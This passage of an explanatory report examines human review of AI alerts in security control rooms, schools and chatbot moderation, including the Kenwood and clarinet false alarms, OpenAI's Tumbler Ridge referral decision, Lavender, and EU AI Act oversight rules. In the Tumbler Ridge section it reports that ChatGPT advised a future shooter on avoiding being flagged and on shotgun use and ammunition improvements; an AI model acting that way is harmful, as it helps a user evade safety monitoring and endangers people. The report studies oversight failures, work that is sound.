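The last three rows are estimates that assume the person's errors and the AI's errors were independent, and that the pair was right whenever both were right alone and wrong whenever both were wrong alone. For the hotel reviews, both would then be wrong in 45% × 27%, or about 12%, of cases. Someone who always knew which to believe could get the other 88% right.

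A person and an AI can do better together than either does alone only if they make different errors, because otherwise neither can correct the other. By these estimates, their errors differed in both tasks. The person must also know when to overrule the AI. People chose well between their own answer and the AI's in the bird task, but in the hotel review task they would have done better to accept the AI's answer every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task overall are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

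It isn't obvious which of these cases alert review resembles. Experienced people were wrong about three times in ten when predicting crimes from short clips, and no study has compared people with the largest current models on the same surveillance footage. If the models are better at judging a clip, then going by these results, a reviewer who sees only the clip will, on average, make the models' verdicts worse. A reviewer who can radio the guard has information that the model lacks, so their errors should differ more from the model's and they will have better grounds for overruling it.

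Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found a similar pattern in more recent experiments, pooling 1,955 results from 420 papers, all about generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that included a score for the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, so the exact figures call for some caution. The overall pattern is more credible because it matches the earlier analysis, which used almost entirely different studies.

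The newer analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which is encouraging for triage because it divides work in this way. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had assigned separate subtasks in advance, and their average gain could have been due to chance. The newer finding is exploratory too, because the studies that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways. The newer analysis also excluded simple classifiers, so it provides little evidence about most camera scanners.

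Another reason not to apply these averages directly to a control room is that the experiments compared people and machines on tasks that each could do alone. In a control room, two operators can't watch 300 cameras unaided, and they may need to ask a man whom he is waiting for, which the software can't do. Triage could clearly improve on two unaided operators even if reviewers made some of the software's individual verdicts worse.

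### Reviewing alerts in working security centres

For the most detailed recent field study, *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) placed two researchers as analysts in a university's security operations centre for 14 months. They found that analysts spent most of their time copying information between systems and only a small part judging whether an alert was a real intrusion. The team therefore built a language-model assistant to collect the evidence and draft a report. It could read the centre's records but not change them, and the analysts made the final decisions.

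Experienced analysts could use the assistant on live alerts during the last four months. In more than 90% of the cases where they used it, they reused its output in the report that closed the alert. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30 to 50% of the time they said the work took by hand. The assistant laid out its evidence as an analyst would have, and later included screenshots of each lookup. Banstola and colleagues concluded that whether analysts adopted the assistant depended most on how easily they could check its output.

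The 90% reuse rate could mean that the assistant was good and the analysts had checked its work, or it could be the result of automation bias. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no control group and analysts chose when to use the assistant. It does support giving reviewers evidence they can check quickly. For the man at the door, that might be the preceding ten minutes of footage, played at high speed, with the moments that raised the score marked.

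Other analysts seem more cautious about relying on these tools. Banstola and colleagues describe a study by Singh and others in which 45 analysts put 3,090 queries to language models over ten months. The analysts mainly asked for help understanding technical data and improving their writing, and made the decisions themselves. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. Most rejected language models for core decisions such as analysing an incident. As they delegated more, their main worry shifted from false alarms to attacks they might miss by relying on the model too much. Many still felt that competition left them little choice but to adopt the models. These are opinions, not counts of missed attacks, but they come from people who use the tools.

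Some centres may let software close alerts without review. *CORTEX* (2025) cites a system called AACT, which imitates analysts' past actions to close harmless alerts and pass on critical ones. It reportedly cuts workload with few misses. Like other software trained on reviewers' verdicts, it could also repeat their mistakes, including those analysts made when they were tired and dismissed alerts too hastily.

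### Changing what the reviewer sees

One proposed remedy for automation bias is to have reviewers record a judgement before they see the machine's label. This makes them examine the clip themselves and lets the organisation compare their first and final answers to see whether the label helped.

There is only weak evidence that hiding the label until reviewers have formed a view protects them from bad advice. The participants in the Merced experiment already had a view when the robot disagreed, and most of them still changed it. Reviewers will also know that the software flagged every clip they see, unless the queue includes some that it didn't flag. Staff could use the random sample of unflagged clips from an audit for this, by mixing it into the ordinary queue.

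Another option is to show how confident the software is. Dadashi, Stedmon and Pridmore (2013), in *Semi-automated CCTV surveillance*, tested this for detecting events and tracking people, using existing camera footage and a simulated system that displayed different levels of confidence information. They measured how much participants relied on the system, how heavy the work felt, and how well participants did on a second task, which indicates spare attention. When the confidence information was reliable, workload fell significantly and spare attention rose significantly. Both changes are useful in a busy control room, but they don't show that verdicts became more accurate, because work can also feel lighter when people stop checking.

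Effects on accuracy are less consistent. In the London face-matching experiments, where only 10% of pairs were mismatches, people were equally accurate whether they saw the system's similarity score or just its verdict. But with only the verdict, they leaned more towards answering "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. At a border, a "match" lets the traveller through, so this bias would favour impostors. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis found no significant overall benefit from displaying the system's confidence.

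One possible reason is that many confidence scores are uninformative. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes an experiment that paired people with several AIs that were each right 66% of the time. The AIs differed in how well their confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones, as measured by AUC, the ranking score described earlier for detectors. For each 0.1 rise in AUC, the pair's accuracy rose by about two percentage points relative to the better of the two alone. Buyers should therefore ask for the AUC of the software's confidence scores as well as its accuracy.

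The score must also be calibrated to the site where it is used. Suppose a vendor tests its software on a collection in which half the clips show an incident, and 90% of the clips scored "90%" do show one. That score raises the odds of an incident from even to 9 to 1, a ninefold increase. At the invented site, where 1 clip in 28,800 shows an incident, the same ninefold increase gives a chance of about 0.03%. Showing the reviewer "90%" would be more misleading than showing no score.

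*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) goes beyond a plain score and proposes a way to align trust signals with the decisions analysts have to make. The paper reports only simulation results, and a trial with people is still being planned.

### Changing the queue

Triage may help reviewers because it makes real incidents less rare in what they see. People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, as in the luggage-screening task described earlier. At the invented site, real incidents make up 1 in 28,800 clips, but 1 in 321 alerts at the lower threshold and 1 in 37 at the higher one.

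This strengthens the case for a strict threshold. If the luggage results carried over, reviewers might miss about 24% of the real alerts at the higher threshold and 37% at the lower one. They would then confirm about 12 of the 16 incidents flagged at the higher threshold, with a tenth of the work, and 11 of the 18 flagged at the lower one. These miss rates are guesses, but they illustrate how passing more alerts to people could lead to fewer confirmed incidents.

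An organisation can further raise the share of alerts that show an incident by planting test cases. Airports do this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into baggage scans. Hodgetts and colleagues explain that this keeps screeners vigilant and makes them more willing to report doubtful items. At the invented site, staff would have to add 48 planted clips to the 592 daily alerts for 1 alert in 10 to show an incident. Reviewing the added clips would take another 48 minutes a day.

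An organisation can also use planted clips to measure its reviewers' hit rate, because it knows the right answers. After ten days it would have 480 results, enough to estimate a hit rate of 80% to within about four percentage points. The system has to reveal each test before anyone sends a guard. Reviewers who become more willing to report incidents will also confirm more false alerts, so the organisation should track how often they do that as well as their hit rate.

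Hodgetts and colleagues doubt that results from still baggage images will carry over to live video. The results seem more applicable to alert review than to live watching, since each clip is short and separate. But a planted clip has to show an event that the testers can already classify, such as an acted theft. It can't test whether a reviewer would recognise a real robber who is trying to look innocent.

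Some direct experimental evidence supports limits on workload. In Kaza and colleagues' radar experiments, classifying a target properly took 9 to 15 seconds, so a person could classify about ten in two minutes. A person who applied the rules correctly would identify 87% of hostile targets and wrongly label 4.6% of the others hostile. The results for 18 people roughly fitted a simple model in which each person classified up to ten targets properly and the rest at random.

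With 15 cases, that model gives a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. The software in the second experiment used cruder rules and had a hit rate of 81% and a false-alarm rate of 18%, so an overloaded person would perform worse than the machine they were meant to correct. The drop is partly due to the experiment's design, because a computer decided unfinished cases at random. In a control room, unfinished alerts would wait or get a hurried glance. The right caseload for people reviewing clips of human behaviour is unknown, but an organisation could find its own by varying the load and checking reviewers' results on planted cases.

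A second reviewer can reduce either missed incidents or wrongly confirmed alerts, depending on how the organisation combines the two verdicts. The table uses the higher threshold and the error rates assumed earlier, with a reviewer missing 20% of real incidents and confirming 5% of false alerts.

| Rule | Real incidents confirmed, of 16 | False alerts confirmed, of 576 | Extra review time a day |
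|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | About 13 | 29 | None |
| Act only if both confirm | About 10 | 1 | 42 minutes |
| Act if either confirms | About 15 | 56 | About 9 hours |

Requiring two people to agree adds little work, because the second person reviews only the 42 or so alerts that the first confirmed. It would almost eliminate mistaken interventions but lose between two and three real incidents a day. That could be a good trade-off if acting on an alert means detaining somebody, but a poor one if it means asking a guard to walk past.

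The table assumes that the two reviewers make errors independently. If they always made the same errors, the second reviewer would add nothing. Both see the same clip with the same red box, and operators in one control room tend to judge scenes alike, so the real benefit is probably somewhere between zero and what the table shows. It will be smaller if the second reviewer knows the first one's verdict. Hodgetts and colleagues mention a British training course that teaches operators to ask colleagues open-ended questions, so as not to pass on their own stereotypes. "What do you think is happening here?" is more likely to produce an independent answer than "Does he look like a robber to you?"

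## What happens between an alert and an action

A reviewer who confirms the alert about the man at the jeweller's door still has to decide what to do about him, or pass the decision to somebody with the authority to make it. The table shows one plausible division of authority at the shopping centre.

| Step | What happens | Who decides | Cost if the man is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss | The reviewer closes the alert | The reviewer | None |
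| Watch | The reviewer keeps a camera on him | The reviewer | Attention lost elsewhere |
| Gather more | The reviewer replays the last ten minutes or radios the guard | The reviewer | A few minutes and some loss of privacy |
| Speak to him | The guard asks whether he needs help | The guard | Mild embarrassment |
| Call the police | The control room reports a suspected robber | A supervisor, then the police | Perhaps a search or an arrest |
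| Cancel | Somebody withdraws the report | The control room, or the police once they have set out | None, if everyone hears of it in time |

Each step calls for a different degree of confidence. The earlier rule for confirming an alert, which weighs the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a miss, can set the threshold for each one. Suppose a robbery nobody stops does 100 units of harm, a polite question to a harmless man does 1, and a police search of him does 50. The guard should then speak to anyone with more than about a 1% chance of being a robber, while the control room should call the police only if the chance is above 33%. In an earlier example, a reviewer put the chance at about 12%, which would justify a question but not a search.

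The rule slightly overstates the value of the polite question, because it assumes that a question would stop a robber as reliably as the police would. But it shows why a verdict of "confirmed" is too coarse to pass on. The man's answer will also change the odds, so the guard may end up dismissing the alert or calling the police.

Once the control room has called the police, it no longer controls the response. The officers usually know only what the caller told the dispatcher, and the caller can easily describe a 12% suspicion as "a suspected robber".

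### An alert that reviewers had already cancelled

On 20 October 2025, police with drawn guns stopped Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after software wrongly flagged his bag of Doritos as a gun. He told The Baltimore Banner that officers ordered him to the ground, handcuffed him, bent him over a police car and searched him. They found the empty bag in his pocket.

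The software, Omnilert, looks for guns in the pictures from more than 7,000 school cameras. Under the county's procedure, trained staff in the school system's central safety department review each alert and either validate or cancel it. If they validate it, the department notifies the police. Principals and some other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only for their information. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the county police and a councilman, gives this timeline:

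| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | The school system's safety director, a safety manager and a facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

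The reviewers had therefore cancelled the alert at least 11 minutes before the principal reported it and about 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. One reviewer worked with the police department, so somebody in each organisation knew about the cancellation.

The principal did not know the alert had been cancelled, according to The Baltimore Banner. Staff in her position also receive cancellations, so she may have been sent the message and not seen it. A principal who believes there may be a gunman at her school has a strong reason to call for help. The software had flagged an object, but the report changed as it was passed on, and officers arrived looking for a person with a weapon.

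People disagree about how bad the software's mistake was. An Omnilert spokesperson said the image closely resembled a gun, while Allen said an officer showed him the picture and it looked like a bag of chips. Short retellings tend to focus on the software's mistake. ICWA's account leaves out the cancellation and describes the software as flagging Allen's behaviour, although the school system says all alerts are based on objects.

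The school system promised to remind staff of the procedure during annual safety training, and told administrators to contact the safety or schools director directly with any concerns. The police promised to remind school officers of the after-hours procedure. Reminders may help, but people must still remember the rule when they think a gunman may be nearby. The system could instead hold back the messages to principals until a reviewer has looked at the image. In this case that would have delayed them by about two minutes, which could matter a great deal in a real attack. Alternatively, the precinct could check with the safety department while officers are on their way.

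None of this would stop false alarms that reviewers confirm. WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports that a few weeks later, an Omnilert alert brought county police to Parkville High School, where staff moved students while officers searched and found no weapon.

### An alert that reviewers passed on

Human reviewers passed on a false alarm at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, on 9 December 2025. Software from the security company ZeroEyes flagged a student who was wearing camouflage and holding a clarinet. According to TechSpot, the company trains its software on images of more than 100 types of firearm and sends possible detections to its own analysts. The analysts alerted the police, and the school went into lockdown.

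The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) describes what followed, drawing on the police report. The alert described a man with a "suspected weapon" held like a shouldered rifle. An officer searched classrooms without finding him. Dispatchers then looked more closely at the image and told the officer that the rifle might be a band instrument. He found the student hiding with others in the band room, dressed as a character from a Christmas film for the school's dress-up day. Unlike the cancellation in Baltimore, this correction reached the officer before he found the student.

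The analysts correctly reported the student's posture but were wrong about the object. The police report that WKMG obtained for *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025) also describes the posture as that of someone shouldering a rifle. The analysts also lacked the context that would have made a costume the obvious explanation, which anyone in the school office could presumably have supplied. The Post's account mentions no call to the school before the police were alerted. But such a call takes time, and a real gunman could start shooting during the delay.

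ZeroEyes denies that its analysts made a mistake. Its co-founder Sam Alaimo told the Post that sending the police was better than not sending them, and that schools want an alert "if you have a fraction of a doubt". By that standard, he has a point. If a school considers a missed gunman 1,000 times as bad as a needless lockdown, then under the rule given above, analysts should forward any image with more than about a 0.1% chance of showing a gunman, and the image of the clarinet probably exceeded that threshold.

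Human review can filter out very little when the bar for passing on an alert is so low. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union argued that reviewers will err towards seeing a weapon when a computer has flagged one and seconds may count. Automation bias may contribute to that, but so does an instruction to pass on every doubtful case, and retraining reviewers to be more sceptical would conflict with that instruction. The right bar depends on how harmful a false alarm is. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network warned that false reports can cause alarm fatigue, and that having armed police search a school for a shooter is dangerous.

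The student was also asked to explain the mistake. In a letter to parents, the principal suggested that they talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, although the student told police he hadn't realised how he was holding the clarinet.

### How an AI company reviews its users

Companies that run chatbots also scan their users' conversations for signs of violence, but unlike a shopping centre, they have no guard who can walk over and ask a question. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, handles such cases.

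At OpenAI, software first flags conversations or accounts, using tools that range from lists of blocked terms to AI models that reason about the text. Trained staff then read the flagged material in context, including surrounding conversations and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate it. Investigators assess escalated cases against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Users can appeal against a ban, but the post describes no way to contest a report to the police.

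A rule like this for deciding when to report a user to the police is a referral standard. It works much like the probability limits in the shopping centre example, but it is expressed in words. "Credible" refers to how likely the harm is, and "imminent" to how soon it might happen. A user who seems quite likely to attack somebody next year could meet the first condition and fail the second.

Banning an account stops the user from getting help with an attack through it, but also ends the conversations in which clearer warnings might have appeared. Leaving the account open to keep watching is hard to defend, because it lets someone who may be planning violence continue using the chatbot. OpenAI has since added a milder step. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* reported in October 2026 that ChatGPT would be able to end chats automatically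 when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI might temporarily pause accounts after several such chats.

The company reports far more users for child sexual exploitation. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports to the American clearing house in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a quarter. OpenAI made just over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. One of many possible reasons for the difference is that an image of child abuse is illegal whatever its owner plans to do next, whereas somebody has to judge whether a description of a shooting is a plan, a novel or a bad joke.

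### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI said it had identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that she had described scenarios of gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. Some urged the company to call, but its leaders decided against it.

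OpenAI banned the account and did not contact the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's AI minister that OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning" from what it could see at the time. Global News' *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions* explains that Canadian privacy law allows a company to disclose personal information when it believes there is a risk of significant harm, but the law does not require it to.

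On 10 February 2026, nearly eight months later, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a local school, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. Once her name was public, the company discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for detecting banned users who return had missed.

The June decision is more fairly judged by what the staff knew then than by the attack in February, but outsiders still can't say whether it was reasonable on that basis. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) summarises conversations published by the magazine Mother Jones. In them, ChatGPT described the effectiveness of a shotgun in a classroom, advised the shooter on how to avoid being flagged, and suggested improvements to an ammunition device she had made with a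 3D printer. CityNews dates the conversations about guns only to the months before the attack, so it is unclear whether they came before the June ban. The people who made the June decision can't be faulted for anything she wrote after the ban, though later messages may make the failure to detect her second account harder to excuse.

The decision to report a user also depends on how many others write similar messages. If 1,000 users a year did so and one of them later attacked somebody, reporting them all would send police to 999 people who would not have attacked anyone. That could still be worthwhile, but the choice is much less obvious than it looks when only the attacker's case is known. OpenAI gave a similar reason, saying it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that needless police involvement can cause, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned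 about Canada shooting suspect months ago*.

Accounts differ on what went wrong inside the company. According to O'Leary, staff applied the standard and the case did not meet it. British Columbia alleges in a lawsuit filed in California in September 2026 that the review team recommended a report to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that company leaders refused. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, notes that no court has tested the allegation. If it is true, the review team reached the conclusion that the province thinks was right, and the failure lay with the company's leaders.

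If O'Leary's version is right, the standard is largely to blame. An attack eight months away is hard to call imminent, so staff may have applied the standard correctly and still dismissed a dangerous person. Many of the warning signs in a protocol such as TRAP-18 can develop over months.

The lawsuit also claims that one telephone call "could have prevented the tragedy". Perhaps it could, but the police had already visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. A report from OpenAI might have prompted another visit and a search for weapons, or officers might have found nothing that allowed them to act. In July 2026 the RCMP were still investigating and a coroner's inquest was yet to come, according to Western Standard's *BC NDP government retains counsel to pursue legal action against OpenAI*. The province's privacy commissioner is also investigating,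 and OpenAI has gone to court to challenge an order to hand over documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

### Changing the referral standard

OpenAI's earlier policy, quoted in TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed 'Dangerous'*, was that it might report conversations that reviewers judged to pose "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". The current standard still requires the risk to be imminent. The main change is in the evidence that staff need, since a user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time.

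O'Leary wrote that, under the revised rules, OpenAI would report the June account if it discovered it today. This claim is hard to evaluate because the company already knew by then what the account's owner had done. A more informative test would be to give the old messages to reviewers who don't recognise the case, mixed with messages from users who never hurt anyone, and see which ones they report.

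She also writes in her letter that OpenAI began refining its criteria several months before February 2026, so the work seems to have started before the attack. She doesn't mention staff going back over accounts they had closed under the older rules. If they had, they might have reported this one in time. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked for a review of this kind in March, covering every message the company had flagged in the past year. Any organisation that changes its standard for action has to decide whether to reopen old cases, because the new standard won't otherwise be applied to them.

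Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company hadn't alerted the police, DW reported. But not everybody wants companies to respond by reporting more people. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), the law professor Michael Geist argued for openness about how companies decide. Vincent Paquin, a psychiatrist at McGill University, told Global News that the case showed the risk of letting AI developers choose their own safety framework. These views are compatible, since a regulator could require companies to publish their standards and results without ordering them to report more people.

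A company's report about a user can lead to an arrest, as in a Brazilian case that Rijo (2026) describes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. OpenAI told the FBI about a user who had allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The FBI told Brazil's justice ministry, and police arrested a 36-year-old farmer. He spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

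The report may have saved a child's life. But the man's lawyer denies his guilt and says that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators lacked context they needed to judge his intent, since a reply such as "Yes, tonight" could answer a question about dinner or about a gun.

### Military targets approved in seconds

In Baltimore, three people spent a minute or two on one image and judged it correctly. The most disputed military case is about whether people spent long enough on each decision to exercise any judgement. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published an investigation by journalist Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. It described Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants.

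According to these officers, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The officers said the main check was whether the target was a man, and that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. If the 37,000 and 10% figures are right, the system marked around 3,700 people by mistake. Checking that the target was a man would catch a woman marked in error, but not a male civilian.

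The Israeli army disputed this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that its information systems are only tools for analysts. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions.

The army and the officers contradict each other about what the system did. Their accounts of the human check could both be partly right, because the army described what its rules required and the officers described what they said happened in practice. The rules could have required an independent examination even if officers had 20 seconds to do it. Records of how long analysts spent on each case, and how many they rejected, would help to establish how the check worked in practice.

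### Where each case went wrong

The table sorts the domestic cases by where something failed. It adds Antioch High School in Nashville, where a student killed a classmate in January 2025. The Post cites a CNN report that the school's gun-detection system missed the weapon because the student was too far from the cameras.

| Case | Detection | Human judgement | Communication | Standard for action |
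|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenwood, Maryland | Wrong: a crisp packet | Right: cancelled | Failed: the principal didn't know | Not the main problem |
| Lawton Chiles, Florida | Wrong: a clarinet | Wrong about the object | Worked: a correction reached the officer | Disputed: very low |
| Antioch, Tennessee | Missed the gun | No alert to judge | Nothing to pass on | Never applied |
| Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia | Found the first account, missed the second | Disputed | No report before the attack | Probably too strict, since loosened |

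A better detector would have prevented both false alarms and might have caught the gun in Nashville. It would not have changed the decision about the first Tumbler Ridge account, which the software had already found. Better judgement by reviewers would not have helped Allen, whose reviewers were right.

If the standards in Florida and British Columbia were wrong, they were wrong in opposite directions. ZeroEyes forwards cases when there is a fraction of a doubt, while OpenAI did not report a case that alarmed its own staff. This may be partly because different people suffer from each mistake. A company that sells gun detection to schools could lose its business over one missed gunman, while a false alarm harms the students. A chatbot company exposes a customer's private conversations with every report, and until this case it had little experience of being blamed for not reporting.

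Some failures fit more than one column. The Florida analysts saw a student who, in Alaimo's words, resembled "a shooter about to do something bad". That is a judgement of intent, but it followed from mistaking the clarinet for a gun. A wrong face match could cause a similar chain of errors in the shopping centre, because a guard who already believes a customer is a thief is more likely to read his anger at being followed as a sign of guilt. The guard could also approach the wrong man because the reviewer's description over the radio fitted two people.

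### What case reports cannot show

These cases became public because something went wrong. An alert that a reviewer correctly cancels, with no police response, seldom makes the news. Baltimore County Public Schools said it had given the councilman examples of Omnilert helping to prevent bad outcomes, but its statement doesn't describe them or say how many alerts its staff review and cancel. Without that number, the public can't tell whether the failure rate is closer to one in 20 cancelled alerts, which would be alarming, or one in 20,000, which would be a good record.

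Companies' reported successes have the same limitation. ZeroEyes told the Post that it had detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years, but that figure doesn't show how many false alerts its analysts passed on or how many weapons they missed. The Florida district pays $250,000 for its subscription, and TechSpot reports that officials declined to say whether the system had ever stopped a real threat.

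OpenAI says its roughly 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 are helping to disrupt violent plots. As Rijo points out, the company did not say how many led to arrests, how the total compares with earlier quarters, or how many users or conversations the referrals came from. One of the two news reports OpenAI cited in support covered the Brazilian case. The farmer left custody on 13 August after 54 days, so police must have arrested him around 20 June, before the quarter began.

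Even a full count of arrests would not show how often the arrangement works. If police visit a user who then does nothing, the visit may have prevented an attack, or the user may never have planned one. An organisation would also have to follow up the cases it dismissed. A control room can review a random sample of unflagged clips, but checking what happened to thousands of chatbot users after their cases were closed would itself require considerable surveillance.

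OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months, with the first due in early 2027. It has not committed to publishing how many referrals it makes in each country or how many accounts it bans. The most useful figures would be the number of cases at each step, from flag to review to referral, and what the police found.

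## Why the law reserves some judgements for people

If software became better than any reviewer at telling robbers from men waiting for their wives, much of the case for human review would disappear. But there would still be some reasons to let a person decide about the man at the jeweller's door, and they help explain why surveillance laws reserve such decisions for people.

### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

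One reason is that somebody has to explain the decision. In England and Wales, a police officer who wants to search someone in the street must first tell them what the search is for and the grounds for it. A person told "The software scored you at 0.93" has nothing to answer, whereas someone told "You left each time the guard came past" can reply that they were standing in the guard's way. A vision-language model can write an explanation like the second one, but it may not describe what produced the alert.

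The man's reply matters only if the person who hears it can change the outcome. A guard can let him go when his wife comes out of the shop. If the software has already locked the door and called the police, his explanation comes too late to prevent that.

People can also use discretion, including the choice not to act when the rules would allow it. A guard who finds the man selling umbrellas without a licence might just tell him to move on. Software could be lenient too, but somebody would have to specify in advance which cases deserve leniency. This is perhaps the weakest of the reasons, because discretion also leaves room for prejudice.

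It is harder to say what a human reviewer adds to responsibility. A court could make a company pay for harm done by its software even if no employee had reviewed anything, much as it could for a faulty boiler. People who are harmed could therefore sue for compensation whether or not there was a reviewer. A reviewer adds a person who could have refused to act and who can be questioned about why they didn't, but this has little value unless they had a real chance to refuse.

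### When the person only signs off

A reviewer with 40 more clips in the queue might confirm the alert about the man after three seconds. The only grounds they could give him would be that the software flagged him. They wouldn't have heard his side or used any discretion, and it would be unfair to blame them for much. But the shopping centre could truthfully say that a person made the decision.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee software. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that most research suggests people can't reliably provide the protection these policies are meant to provide. He adds that assuming they can creates a false sense of security and makes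 vendors and policymakers less accountable for the harm their systems do.

After a wrongful detention in the shopping centre, the vendor could say that its product only gives advice, and the manager could say that a trained reviewer confirmed the alert. The reviewer would then take the blame, although other people chose the software, the threshold and the length of the queue.

Green's first claim is about how well people correct machines, and the evidence is more mixed than his conclusion implies. Reviewers often follow bad advice, but the staff in Baltimore County cancelled the alert about the crisp packet within two minutes. His point about accountability holds even if some reviewers do well, because an organisation can use human review as an excuse without checking whether it works.

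He does not propose simply removing the people. He wants public agencies to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the system. This would put the burden of proof on the agency. But good evidence about a particular control room may be available only after the system has been running there for some time.

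A law that requires human review can demand that the reviewer is present, is competent, has enough time, has the power to overrule the machine, or records their reasons. The reviewer who confirmed the alert in three seconds was present, and may have been competent and free to overrule the machine.

### European bans already in force

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a short list of uses and imposes extra duties on a longer list of uses it classes as high-risk. The original bans have applied since 2 February 2025.

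One of them prohibits AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality traits. It exempts software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

This exception assumes that the facts come before the software is used, whereas in triage the alert comes first and a person looks for the facts afterwards. If a guard has seen a man forcing a jeweller's back door, the police may use software to help assess his part in the break-in, but they are not allowed to start with a score based only on his age, address and debts.

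An alert for lingering probably falls outside the ban, since it depends on what the man is doing there and makes no prediction about him. The boundary isn't entirely clear, because the Act uses data protection law's definition of profiling, which includes predicting people's behaviour and movements. The word "solely" also allows systems that combine profiling with other evidence. The Act treats these systems as high-risk when the police use them to predict offending.

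Another ban prevents employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The shopping centre couldn't use such software to find out which of its guards were unhappy, and having a person check the results wouldn't make it lawful. But the ban doesn't cover the centre's customers.

The Act generally treats emotion recognition outside workplaces and schools as high-risk. Its definition of emotion recognition includes inferring intentions from biometric data, which can include measurements of a person's face or walk. Software that claims to detect from the man's walk that he means to rob the shop could therefore be high-risk. If the software only counts the minutes he has stood there, it probably isn't high-risk, and the Act's human-oversight rules would not apply to it. Vendors therefore have a reason not to claim that their products detect intentions.

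A further ban covers police use of live face matching in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding abduction victims, preventing an imminent threat to life and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. Police normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority, and they may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on a match.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves these bans unchanged and adds two others, on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. It also softens a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient "AI literacy", an understanding of the systems they use. They must now take measures to support it, but need not guarantee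 that any individual reaches a specific level.

### European oversight rules from December 2027

The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Most of the high-risk surveillance uses described here belong to the first group.

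Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the person in charge must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to stop the system.

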